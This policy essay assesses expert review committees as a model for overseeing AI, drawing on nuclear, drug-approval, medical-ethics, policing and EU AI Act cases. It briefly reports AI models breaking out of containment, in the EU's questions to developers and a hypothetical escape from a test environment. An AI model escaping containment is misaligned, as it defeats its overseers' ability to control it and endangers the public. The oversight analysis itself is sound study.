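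On 23 May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to cut the committee's personnel and functions to the minimum that the law requires. The NRC interprets that minimum as reporting on new reactors and on proposed safety standards. Executive Order 14300 (Daily Compilation of Presidential Documents, 2025) also required the committee's licence reviews to focus on issues that are "truly novel or noteworthy", and gave the NRC at most 18 months to decide on a new reactor.

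The NRC published a rule on 17 November 2026 to carry out the order, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum*. The rule takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless the agency receives significant adverse comments by 17 December.

| Subject | What the rule does |
|---|---|
| Applications for new reactors | Keeps the committee's review but narrows it to novel or noteworthy safety issues |
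| Renewals of existing licences | Ends the NRC's duty to refer them |
| Changes to existing licences and permits | Drops the wording that allows the NRC to refer them |
| The NRC's safety research | Ends the committee's review every three years |
| Proposals for new regulations | Ends the committee's right to make them and get a response within 90 days |
| Size | Sets a minimum of seven members; the law already sets a maximum of 15, and the committee has had nine over the past year |

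The right to a response within 90 days mattered because it let the committee raise a problem nobody had asked about. The commissioners can still request a study, but they are unlikely to request one on a danger they have overlooked.

According to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026), the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, defends the rule as a way to focus the committee's expertise on issues that need it, and the committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supports it. Some narrowing is reasonable, because nine experts have limited time and the tenth copy of a familiar reactor needs less of it than the first. But a licence renewal concerns an ageing plant, where familiar dangers can grow. The saving is also small, at about $390,000 a year by the NRC's estimate. Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, objected when Trump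 signed the order, telling Government Executive (2025) that the committee had added members and expertise to handle new designs and would now have to shed people.

The president's order left in place the duties that Congress wrote into the Atomic Energy Act, but those that exist only in NRC regulations are about to end. An expert committee for AI would therefore need its main powers in a statute. Congress could still remove that protection, and the House has already passed a bill that would turn the president's instruction into law.

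### Drug approval: a vote before the decision

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has committees of outside experts for different kinds of medicine. Since 2007, the law has required the FDA to send a drug with a new active ingredient to one of these committees before approval, or to explain in its decision letter why it did not. At the meeting, the manufacturer and the FDA's own reviewers present the evidence, members of the public can usually speak, and the committee votes on questions that the FDA has written. The vote isn't binding, but the responsible official has 90 days to consider the advice and either tell the manufacturer the decision or explain the delay. The official must also record the reasons for the final decision.

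Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, examined all 409 meetings of the FDA's human drug committees from 2010 to 2021. Across all the types of decision they could compare, the FDA acted in line with 262 of 298 votes (88%). For new drugs, they measured agreement at two times.

| When they counted | Votes for approval that the FDA followed | Votes against approval that the FDA followed |
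|---|---|---|
| One year after the vote | 127 of 149 (85%) | 58 of 66 (88%) |
| 30 November 2022 | 142 of 147 (97%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |

The second row leaves out eight votes that the committees later replaced with new ones. The FDA eventually approved the drug after a third of the negative votes in that row, but most of those approvals came much later, so they did not necessarily overrule the committee. Half of the drugs approved after a negative vote waited at least 700 days, compared with 74 days after a positive vote. By the time of a late approval, the manufacturer may have had new evidence, which the committee usually didn't advise on because the FDA rarely called it back. In six cases the FDA asked a committee again about a drug it had rejected, and each time the committee changed its mind.

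Zhang, Schwartz and Ross seemed to reach the opposite conclusion about disagreements in *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (2019). They studied 376 meetings from 2008 to 2015 and found that the FDA departed from the advice 22% of the time. RAPS's *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree* reported that the FDA was stricter than a favourable vote in 75% of those cases (roughly 62 decisions) and more lenient than an unfavourable vote in 25% (roughly 21).

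The timing of the count explains most of the difference. Zhang and colleagues looked only at the first year after each vote. In Daval and colleagues' figures for new drugs, the FDA and its committee disagreed on 30 at the one-year mark, and the FDA was stricter in 22 of those cases (73%). By November 2022 there were 25 disagreements, and the FDA was more lenient in 20. So the FDA often delays approving a drug after a favourable vote, and it often approves a drug some years after the committee voted against it. Anyone measuring whether an AI company follows its committee's advice should set the date of the count in advance.

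The 88% agreement rate should also be compared with the rate expected by chance. Of the new drugs in the 2022 count, the committees voted for 71% and the FDA had approved 78%. If the votes and the decisions had been unrelated, they would still have agreed about 62% of the time (0.71 × 0.78 + 0.29 × 0.22). The actual rate is well above that, but we can't tell from it who influenced whom. Daval and colleagues offer three explanations: the advisers persuade the FDA, they predict what it was going to do anyway, or the FDA arranges the meeting to get the answer it wants.

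The third explanation is plausible because the FDA writes the question and chooses many of the members for each meeting. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* covers 88 meetings, in which half of the 1,315 participants were temporary members. The FDA's decisions matched the temporary members' view in 87.5% of cases and the permanent members' view in 80.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. This gives little support to the idea that the FDA packs its committees, though it doesn't rule it out.

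Public votes make it embarrassing to overrule a committee. In 2021 the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after a nearly unanimous vote against it, and three advisers resigned. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim, co-authored the study by Daval and colleagues, so he had a personal interest in the subject. Such approvals are rare. Citeline's *Advisory Committee Disagreement With US FDA On Approval Decisions An Increasingly Rare Event* reported a study that counted six approvals after a negative vote in six years.

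An agency can avoid the embarrassment by not holding a meeting. FDA committee meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021. Daval and colleagues cite earlier research which found that the share of new drugs sent to a committee before approval fell from over half in 2010 to 6% in 2021. The FDA must refer a new drug to a committee or explain why it didn't, but this duty did not prevent the decline because nobody has to accept the explanation. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of earlier studies, suggests that the FDA avoids reconvening committees before controversial reversals to protect its reputation. Counts of meetings can't establish that motive, and cost or the pandemic could explain some of the decline. A high rate of agreement with committees is worth much less if the agency asks for advice on only a few decisions.

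### When the agency is also the user

An agency that uses AI has to judge its own project, so the advice usually comes from colleagues. Australia's federal government set out steps for this in a pilot version of its AI assurance framework, and the Digital Transformation Agency's *Internal review and next steps* describes the last of them.

First, a legal adviser must sign a statement on whether the project meets legal requirements. The team then lists every medium or high risk and every question it answered "no" to. An internal governance body, which the head of the agency designates, must review the assessment. It can accept medium risks, recommend ways to reduce them, or recommend that the project not proceed. If a high risk remains, the agency must consider whether an external review would help, but it need not commission one. If it commissions a review, it must consider each recommendation,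 decide which to adopt and record its response.

That last step is a version of "comply or explain", with no deadline and no outside reader. The framework also leaves external review optional when an agency still rates a project high risk after its own review, which is when it would be most useful. Such an agency is probably keen on the project, so it would be safer to make external review compulsory at that point. Agencies tested the pilot in 2024 and the government has since revised its AI policy, so the current procedure may differ.

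The state of New South Wales comes closer to having a standing expert committee. Its AI Review Committee, made up of specialists from inside and outside government, advises on high-risk projects under the state's AI assessment framework. Agencies first assess their own projects, and those rated high-risk can go to the committee. The committee makes recommendations, but the agency remains responsible for the decision. As with the project leaders in China, a team that underrates its project's risks may never go before the committee. Random checks of projects that agencies have rated low-risk would show how often that happens.

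American federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It still governed their AI inventories in 2026. Each large agency must have an AI governance board under a senior official, usually its deputy head. The strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had until April 2026 to meet those rules.

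An agency that uses a model to pick out disability claims for refusal, for example, has to test the model and write an impact assessment. Somebody in the agency who did not work on the model must review it independently, and an official then accepts the remaining risk in writing. The reviewer can't stop the model, since the official can sign even if the review is unfavourable, but the signature shows who was responsible.

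The agency's chief AI officer can also waive a requirement for a particular system, but only after finding in writing that meeting it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical work. The agency reports its waivers to the budget office and publishes a summary of each. Without a waiver, the agency must stop using a system that falls short. The waiver rule is the better part of this scheme because outsiders can learn that an agency made an exception and why. The independent reviewer's objections deserve the same treatment. An agency could publish a short summary of any objection that its official overruled, without revealing the system's details.

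### The EU scientific panel's alerts

The EU's scientific panel can warn the authorities about an AI model without being asked. It advises the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). They serve renewable two-year terms and may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. The Commission picks the chair, on the panel's recommendation, and can dismiss members who break the rules on independence or confidentiality.

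The panel's strongest tool is a "qualified alert". Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, it can issue one if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the act's conditions for "systemic risk". The act presumes systemic risk when a model's training used more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure.

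Suppose some members suspect that a new model could help attackers shut down hospital networks. The rapporteur, the member in charge of the task, wants the developer's test results. At least a third of the panel, or 20 members, must authorise the request. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate. If the office finds that it is, the Commission can demand the documents from the developer.

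At least 31 members must then vote for the alert, but only the rapporteur and two other members may read the confidential documents. The other 57 have to rely on what those three can tell them, so the panel has the same weakness as a committee that shares one briefing. The panel should at least choose readers with different specialities and ask each for a separate opinion.

The alert has to name a contact at the developer and set out the facts and the panel's reasons. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act. It can ask for more information, in which case the two weeks start only once the alert is complete. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to respond in several ways:

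- demand documents and information from the developer;
- evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do it;
- ask the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model;
- designate the model as one with systemic risk, which brings extra duties such as reporting serious incidents.

Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But Article 90 provides only that the Commission "may" use its powers, so it isn't required to. If the AI Office decides not to act, it closes the alert. The regulation requires the Office to give reasons when it refuses the panel's request for information, but not when it closes an alert, which is the more serious decision. The Commission could easily add that requirement and publish the reasons with confidential details removed.

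The fee rules may also discourage alerts. Members receive a fee for leading or contributing to tasks that the AI Office has requested, but the regulation provides no fee for alerts they prepare on their own initiative.

In July 2025, *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission planned to rely on these alerts during the year before its full powers began. The panel had no members until June 2026, so it could have issued alerts in at most the last two months of that year.

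So far the panel has mostly advised the AI Office by contributing to its requests for information from companies. The Office sent its first formal requests on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. After a special meeting on 9 October, the panel contributed questions to requests that went to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent incidents. The companies had to say how often models had broken out of containment, whether this had affected the EU, and what they had changed as a result. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes this work and the panel's meeting on 23 November but mentions no qualified alert.

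Helping to write questions may be more useful than an alert at this stage, because a developer has to answer the Commission but not the panel. But the AI Office decides which questions to send. If the panel and the Office disagree about a danger, only an alert puts the panel's own view on record.

Better questions may also uncover decisions that test results don't show. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) points out that developers decide what "safe" means, which evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing, and that they don't have to disclose these as decisions. An internal committee's minutes would contain many of them, so the AI Office could ask for the minutes as well as the test results.

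### What Illinois and California require

In July 2026, the governor of Illinois signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), the first American law that requires frontier AI developers to hire independent auditors. The audit requirement covers developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year and has no equivalent in California or New York law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

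Under Illinois's frontier AI safety law, companies must disclose information to the state and protect whistleblowers starting on 1 January 2027, and must have a safety framework and an annual audit starting on 1 January 2028, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Companies must also report safety incidents. *Illinois Advances AI Safety Bill With New Oversight Requirements* describes the bill before it became law, when it gave companies 72 hours from discovery to report and put the state's emergency management agency in charge of the reporting system.

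California's main law on these developers, SB 53, dates from 2025 and took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must also send that office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. SB 53 does not require an audit. Two other California bills, as introduced in 2025, would have done more to establish outside checks. AB 1405 proposed a state scheme to enrol AI auditors, and SB 813 proposed private bodies to certify AI models.

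None of these reporting duties covers the findings of a company's own committee. If a committee votes six to one against a release and management goes ahead, the state may not find out unless there is an incident. The company might mention the vote in a risk summary, but it writes the summary itself.

A committee's advice can also reach a regulator indirectly, through the company's published framework. If the framework promises that no model will be released without the committee's approval, a release against the committee's vote breaches it. In California that breach can lead to a penalty. In Illinois, an auditor checking compliance from 2028 could find it in the minutes. The more precisely a company describes its committee's power, the more easily the state can enforce it, but this also gives the company a reason to be vague. Legislators could remove that incentive by requiring every developer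 to attach its committee's recommendation, and any dissent, to the risk summaries it already sends.

Members can also report directly to the authorities. Illinois creates confidential reporting channels and protects employees who raise safety concerns, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. California protects employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on a company's committee would probably qualify in both states, but a professor who advises it from outside may not be an employee. According to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), the EU's AI Office takes anonymous reports from anyone with a professional connection to a model's developer, including contractors, and lets them stay anonymous while answering follow-up questions. The professor could use that channel.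 Illinois and California should extend their protection to outside committee members, because they are often the easiest for a company to drop.

### Secrecy, lawsuits and open meetings

Committee members usually promise the company confidentiality, and a regulator that receives their advice must also protect trade secrets. Members can still send advice to a regulator without breaching either duty if the law clearly permits the disclosure. Secrecy does more harm after the advice arrives, because the agency can ignore a private warning without the public knowing, as the Atomic Energy Commission did with the report on Fermi 1.

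The risk of lawsuits may discourage committees from putting warnings in writing. If a committee warns in a March memo that a model might escape from its test environment, and the model escapes in July, a lawyer for the victims can use the memo to show that the company knew of the risk. Management may therefore prefer to hear such concerns in conversation, or to have lawyers commission the review. American courts generally protect confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, though not the underlying facts. A company that gives a protected report to a regulator usually loses that protection against everyone else, so it has a strong reason not to volunteer the report.

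American hospitals faced a similar difficulty with reports of medical errors. A 2005 federal law lets them send these reports to approved safety organisations and keeps the reports out of most lawsuits, but patients can still obtain the ordinary medical records. An AI law could similarly protect a committee's analysis when a company sends it to a regulator. The protection should not cover test results and incident records, because a company could then hide evidence of its negligence by passing it through a committee.

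The Federal Advisory Committee Act generally requires groups that advise US federal agencies to announce their meetings, open them to the public and keep minutes, though they can close a session to protect trade secrets or national security. The act doesn't normally cover a private body that gives its opinion to the government. In 1989 the Supreme Court held that it did not cover the American Bar Association's committee on judicial candidates, even though the Justice Department regularly sought the committee's views. An AI company's own committee could therefore advise an agency without opening its meetings. The act would probably apply if the agency set up a joint panel of members from several companies' committees.

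Open meetings have worked well for drugs. Daval and colleagues studied 409 meetings, and only two were too closed for them to identify the topic. Open meetings sometimes revealed trial results that would otherwise have stayed confidential. They would suit AI less well when a committee has to discuss how a model broke into a network. Agencies also normally have to give at least 15 days' notice of a meeting, which can be too slow. Only a week passed between the outage at OpenAI on 4 July 2026 and the start of the break-in at Hugging Face. The rules allow shorter notice in exceptional circumstances, and an AI panel would need to use that exception often. It could still publish its vote and a summary afterwards.

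### Why the regulator keeps the last word

A regulator usually can't promise to do whatever a committee recommends, because lawmakers gave the power to the regulator and it is accountable for how that power is used. In 2004 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that American agencies may not hand their decisions to outside bodies unless Congress has clearly allowed it. An agency can therefore take advice from a company's committee but can't treat the committee's approval as its own.

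Regulators should have to decide independently, because committees make mistakes and see only part of the problem. For example, the reactor committee judges whether a plant is safe, while the NRC also has to apply the law on environmental effects. But regulators should still explain their decisions.

In 2002, a European court ruled that an EU institution that departs from its scientific committee's opinion must give specific reasons, at a scientific level at least equal to that of the opinion. Pfizer had sued over an EU ban on an antibiotic it made for animal feed, which the EU imposed although its scientific committee saw no immediate risk to public health. The court upheld the ban. It is unclear whether the ruling would help anyone challenge the closing of an alert from the AI panel, since the AI Act leaves the choice to the Commission. Legislators could settle the matter by writing the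 same standard into the act. The AI Office could still reject an alert, but it would have to give reasons that the panel's experts could check.

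## Evidence on whether review committees work

A duty to answer a committee's advice is useful only if the advice is good. A committee works if it improves projects, prevents harm and causes few needless delays, but few organisations measure any of these.

### What the usual figures leave out

Four of the eight review boards that Hadley and colleagues studied had no stated measure of success or had not yet chosen one. The others mostly counted things like approvals, registered tools and overdue findings. Only one board, in a health organisation, listed the number of problems it caught before deployment.

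A committee's approval rate is hard to interpret. If it approves 95% of projects, its members may be careless, but they may also have fixed weak projects before voting, or developers may have stopped proposing bad ones. The number of meetings doesn't measure how well the committee reviews projects.

One finance board judged its success by the absence of public failures. That measure is closer to what matters, but public failures may be too rare to distinguish a good committee from a useless one. Suppose a company runs 50 models, each with a 1% chance of failing publicly in a given year. Without a committee, the company has about a 60% chance of a year with no public failures (0.99^50). A committee that halved each model's risk would raise that chance only to about 78%.

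One interviewee said that responsible-AI staff are often among the first to be fired, because they score badly on measures of code and efficiency and nobody sees the failures they prevent.

### Fifty years of medical review boards

Medicine has far more experience with compulsory review. In 1932, the US Public Health Service began a study of syphilis at Tuskegee, Alabama, that enrolled hundreds of African American men. Penicillin was the standard treatment by 1943, but the men with syphilis did not get it, and the study went on until the Associated Press exposed it in 1972. In 1974, Congress required institutions that applied for federal health research grants to set up an institutional review board, a committee that reviews research on people before it starts.

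US federal rules require an institutional review board to have at least five members, including at least one who is not a scientist. The board can approve a study, demand changes or refuse it, so it has more power than many AI committees. About 2,300 of these boards operate in the United States.

Review boards can reach very different conclusions about the same study. In 2006, a team led by the physician Lee Green reported that it had submitted one observational study to boards at 43 sites of the US veterans' health system. The team had designed the study to qualify for a short review under federal rules. Ten boards gave it one, 31 insisted on a full review, one exempted it from review, and one rejected it as too risky. Approval took between 52 and 798 days. The boards can't all have judged the study's risk correctly. The comparison doesn't show how they would have handled a dangerous study.

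### The fictitious device

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, tested three commercial review boards by sending them a plan for a fictitious medical trial. *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009) describes how GAO investigators invented a medical device company, a researcher with a forged medical licence, and a device to help women heal after surgery. The device matched several of the government's examples of "significant risk".

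One board approved the plan by seven votes to none. It asked the investigators to rewrite the consent form so that a ten-year-old could read it, and they did. But it accepted their false claim that the FDA had already cleared the device, although a search of the agency's online database would have cast doubt on that claim. It also never asked for the results of the animal tests that the plan mentioned.

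The other two boards asked such detailed questions that the investigators gave up. One asked for the animal results and the other for a diagram of the surgical cuts. A member of one of these boards called the plan the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". None of the three boards questioned the forged licence.

This test is unusually informative because the right answer was known in advance, but it covered only three boards. The investigators picked boards that asked for little paperwork at the start, and even in a random sample, one approval out of three would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%. The test shows that a board can approve a dangerous study on false evidence, but not how often boards do so. It also involved deliberate fraud, whereas an AI team is more likely to leave out a bad result or misread it. Asking for the animal results would have helped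 in either case, and an AI committee can similarly ask for raw test results when a team sends only a summary.

ProPublica identified the board that approved the device as Coast IRB, of Colorado. Coast said in a statement that it had thought its members' professional credentials protected its system well. After the FDA sent it a warning letter, Coast stopped approving new studies and then closed, leaving about 300 active trials to move to other boards, according to CenterWatch's *Coast IRB to Close in Wake of GAO Investigation*.

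### What inspectors check

GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) examined how the government oversees these boards. The FDA carried out an average of 133 inspections a year from 2010 to 2021, while the health department's office for protecting research subjects aimed for three or four routine inspections a year. More than 1,600 organisations run boards that review research the department supports, so inspecting each organisation once would take the office more than 400 years at four inspections a year.

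The FDA found violations serious enough for official action in 4% of its inspections, while the health department's office found that the board had broken at least one rule in 52% of its routine inspections. The two agencies inspect different boards and use different categories, so the gap is weak evidence of how good the boards are.

Both agencies check whether boards follow the rules, but this does not show whether the boards protect people. The most common faults behind the FDA's warnings and restrictions were inadequate minutes and missing written procedures. A board can keep good minutes and still make a bad decision. Coast's minutes, for example, recorded its unanimous vote and its opinion that the device was "probably very safe".

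Neither agency had assessed whether the boards protect people, although the health department's inspector general had called in 1998 for work on performance measures. Researchers, sponsors and hospitals also protect patients, which makes it hard to isolate what a board adds. GAO recommended that the agencies consult experts on possible measures and adopt them where appropriate. The agencies consulted experts, and GAO marked the recommendation as implemented, although the department had adopted no new measure.

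After half a century of medical review boards, nobody can say how much harm they prevent. This doesn't prove that the boards fail, but an AI committee that doesn't collect evidence from the start probably won't be able to say how much harm it prevents either.

### Stanford's condition on funding

*ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes the first year of Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review, which researchers had to complete before receiving grant money from a large AI programme at the university. Applicants described their project's risks to society and explained how its design would reduce them. At least two academics from different fields read each proposal and sent comments. The programme made the final funding decision.

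The panel reviewed 41 proposals and asked for a response from all six large projects and ten of the 35 small ones. It eventually supported every project, but some changed during the review. After the panel asked whether schools might use AI tutors to replace teachers, the team building them committed to designing them for classrooms with a teacher present. The team also promised to test them with diverse groups of students.

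The panel got less from a team developing a sensor to detect stress at work. The panel asked which design features would stop employers from using the sensor to spy on staff. The team's reply covered data protection but not what would happen once companies sold the technology. The panel settled for a promise to explain the privacy features, and why they matter, in every paper from the project, though employers could ignore those papers.

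Leaders of 23 of the 35 small projects replied to a survey. Of these, 58% said the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again. The share reporting an influence among all 35 could range from about 38%, if none of the other 12 had felt any, to about 72%, if all of them had.

Among researchers whom the panel had asked to respond, 67% reported an influence. At most ten of the 23 could have been in that group, so roughly half of the others must also have reported one. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from writing the statement and reading the comments, which everyone did, rather than from the negotiations that followed. If so, a committee could get much of the benefit with little effort by asking every team the right questions before the team starts work.

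The survey measures opinions and has no comparison group. Bernstein and colleagues point out that they didn't know how the researchers had approached ethics beforehand, and that a few of the researchers had applied because of the review. Bernstein and colleagues had also designed the scheme themselves, although they had outsiders conduct the interviews. After one year, it was too early to tell whether the teams would keep their promises or whether anyone would be better off.

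### What interviews can establish

Hadley and colleagues concluded that review boards were among the more effective ways for an organisation to govern its AI. Their study is a good source on how boards operate, but it gives this conclusion only weak support. They deliberately chose interviewees who were likely to take part in responsible-AI work, and they didn't compare models that boards had reviewed with unreviewed ones. Seven interviewees thought a board would be promising, but they didn't have one and so weren't reporting results.

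The interviews are more useful for learning what boards need. Ten interviewees said that AI governance has to fit into an organisation's existing controls, and six mentioned support from its leaders.

### Predicting violence in the West Midlands

West Midlands Police in England have had a data ethics committee since 2019. Its members include academics, police representatives and local residents. It advises on tools from the force's data laboratory, but the chief constable and the elected police commissioner decide what to do. Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing*, interviewed 26 people, read the committee's minutes and examined two of the tools.

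They found two clear cases of influence. One involved a project to predict who would commit a gun or knife offence in the next two years. Its developers claimed a figure of 54%, and the committee repeatedly told them that this wasn't good enough. The developers later found an error in the code that the committee had missed, and the true figure was much lower. They shelved the project, partly because of the committee's objections.

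The other case was a model that estimates whether a known offender will move on to seriously harmful crime. The police removed records of stop-and-searches in which officers had found nothing, because such records may reflect whom officers choose to stop. A police interviewee said the model lost no accuracy as a result.

The same model shows what a committee can miss. The laboratory's tests from September 2021 to April 2022 found it 92% accurate. It correctly flagged 75% of the people who went on to commit seriously harmful crimes and correctly cleared 93% of those who didn't, but only 38% of the people it flagged went on to commit such crimes. These figures imply roughly the following results for every 1,000 offenders.

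| | Went on to seriously harmful crime | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 41 | 66 | 107 |
| Not flagged | 13 | 880 | 893 |
| Total | 54 | 946 | 1,000 |

The model classified 921 people correctly, but a model that flagged nobody would have classified 946 correctly. For anyone the police might visit because of a flag, the 38% matters far more than the 92%. The 38% was lower than in the first tests. The minutes from November 2022 onwards don't mention this drop, though members may have raised it, since minutes aren't a full transcript. A committee should ask for a table like this one whenever a model is meant to detect something rare.

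Nobody outside the force can say how often it followed the committee's advice, because no public document systematically records this. In interviews, one police representative could not remember ignoring a recommendation, and a committee member said that almost every project got better, but another member thought that some revisions had missed the point of the criticism. The committee often didn't see projects again once the police were using them.

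Marion Oswald, who led the study, has chaired the committee since it began. Her co-authors and the published minutes provide some check, but interviewees may have spoken more favourably about the committee than they would have to a stranger. Oswald (2023), a letter about the government's plans for AI regulation, called for a regular process to collect and share lessons from the recommendations and outcomes of such reviews.

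### Following the same work over time

Comparing the same project before and after review would give better evidence. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) does this for scientific papers, examining whether they change between submissions after a conference reviewer flags an ethical concern. Earlier research had examined single rounds of review. Conferences have many flagged papers to study. ICLR, a large AI conference, screened 190 in 2023. NeurIPS, another large AI conference, accepted several papers conditionally and rejected one on ethical grounds in 2021.

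Authors revise papers for other reasons, so a fair test must compare flagged papers with similar unflagged ones. A revised paper may also describe the same risky system in more careful words.

To find out whether review prevents harm, an organisation could randomly assign low-risk projects to a full or a brief review and count the serious problems that follow. If 10% of projects cause a serious problem after a brief review and 5% after a full one, researchers would need about 430 projects in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Few companies have that many projects, but several could pool their results. The experiment would have to exclude high-risk projects, which matter most, because they should always get the full review.

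### Do committees only lend respectability?

Four of Hadley and colleagues' 17 interviewees worried that AI governance could become marketing or a performance without substance. The GAO investigation shows how official recognition can mislead people. Besides the device company, the investigators invented a review board with no medical expertise and only a mailbox for an office. They registered it with the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and advertised it as "HHS approved". A real company then sent it a plan for trials that involved invasive surgery.

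The department also approved an application from the fictitious device company that named the fictitious board as its reviewer. Staff at one of the boards that rejected the device said the approval number on the company's website had made the company more credible. Three department employees handled about 600 registrations and applications a month and did not check whether the information in them was true. The department later added a notice to its website that registration is not a sign of competence.

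Review committees have sometimes changed AI projects. After review, police in the West Midlands took data out of a model, and the Stanford team changed its plans for AI tutors. But these are the cases that researchers could find, and nobody knows how many projects went through review unchanged. Google's council changed nothing, because Google closed it before the members met. An organisation that cites its committee as a safeguard should therefore have to say what the committee has changed.

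### Do they slow useful work?

Review can cause long delays for little benefit. Half of the veterans' sites in Green's study took more than 286 days to approve it. About three-quarters of the sites sent the application back at least once, but only 12% required any change to the study's procedures or substance. Most of the rest wanted different wording in the consent form.

Much of that waste came from asking 43 boards the same question. Since 2020, American institutions that work together on federally funded research have generally had to rely on a single board. This should save time, but a mistake by that board now affects every site. An AI company with separate privacy, security and ethics reviews could reduce duplication by combining the paperwork while keeping the judgements separate.

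The AI studies describe a lighter burden. At Stanford, 25 of the 35 small projects passed without the researchers having to respond. Northumbria University, where Oswald works, reported that the West Midlands committee did not impede operational policing. One police interviewee disagreed, complaining that finished tools sat unused while staff waited for permission they didn't need. That looks like a misunderstanding about who decides, which the chief constable could clear up with a written rule.

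Speed is also a poor guide to quality. The fictitious review board attracted its customer with the slogan "Fast Approval!", and Coast advertised quick reviews too. GAO reported in 1996 that some boards spent only one or two minutes on each review. A delay is needless if nobody learns anything from it. A committee can check this by recording what each extra week of review changed.

### Do they drift into box-ticking?

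Coast improved the wording of a consent form for a fictitious device. Wording is easy to check, and a board that corrects it can feel thorough without asking whether the device is safe. Inspectors who look for missing meeting minutes also encourage boards to focus on paperwork rather than safety.

Drift isn't inevitable, since two of the three boards asked the right questions about the same device. Stanford's panel also noticed that researchers were naming risks on its form and then arguing that they were unlikely, so it began to require a specific design decision in response to each risk. In the West Midlands, a committee member wondered whether the work was "tick-box compliance" but couldn't tell, because members didn't see enough of what happened afterwards. Reporting results back to the members would help them notice if their reviews had become a formality.

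The best remedy is to test the committee. GAO's list of possible measures includes mock protocols, in which a board reviews an invented study with known ethical problems. An AI company could similarly have someone outside the committee and the project teams write up an invented project with a planted fault, such as test data that overlap with the training data. Even ten tests would be informative, because a committee that catches half of such faults has about a 5% chance of catching eight or more out of ten. Members might resent being tricked, but the company could tell them that tests happen without saying when.

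### What a committee could publish

A committee can't measure every harm it prevents, but it can publish figures that are harder to misread than counts of approvals and meetings. The table gives an invented example for a committee that reviews 40 projects in a year.

| Measure | Example | What could distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Projects changed | 14 of 40 | Counting changes of wording |
| Advice overruled | 5 of 60 recommendations | Members avoid unwelcome advice |
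| Conditions met on time | 45 of 50 | Easy conditions or extended deadlines |
| Problems that review missed | 6 found within a year, against 18 caught in review | Nobody looks for problems after release |
| Waiting time | Median of 12 working days | Leaving out days spent waiting for documents |

A project should count as changed only if the team dropped it or altered its data, design, safeguards or permitted uses. Removing the stop-and-search records would count, but simplifying a consent form would not. The committee should also describe a few of the changes, because cancelling one weapon may matter more than making a dozen small corrections.

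A low number of overruled recommendations is ambiguous evidence of whether a committee works, as is the FDA's high rate of agreement with its advisers. Publishing the most important disagreements, with management's reasons, would help readers judge.

Problems found after review are the most valuable measure of whether it works, but also the easiest to neglect. In the example, review caught 18 of 24 known problems, or 75%. That share will fall as more missed problems are found, so the committee should use the same follow-up period every year. It should also have someone re-examine a random sample of approved projects, because otherwise the team that checks least will appear to have the best record. An increase in late discoveries may only mean that people are looking harder.

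The figures also need precise definitions. One organisation with eight medical review boards told GAO that it had entered the total number of studies reviewed by all eight under each board, so the federal register counted its work eight times. An AI committee should publish the numbers behind every percentage and let an external auditor recount a sample.
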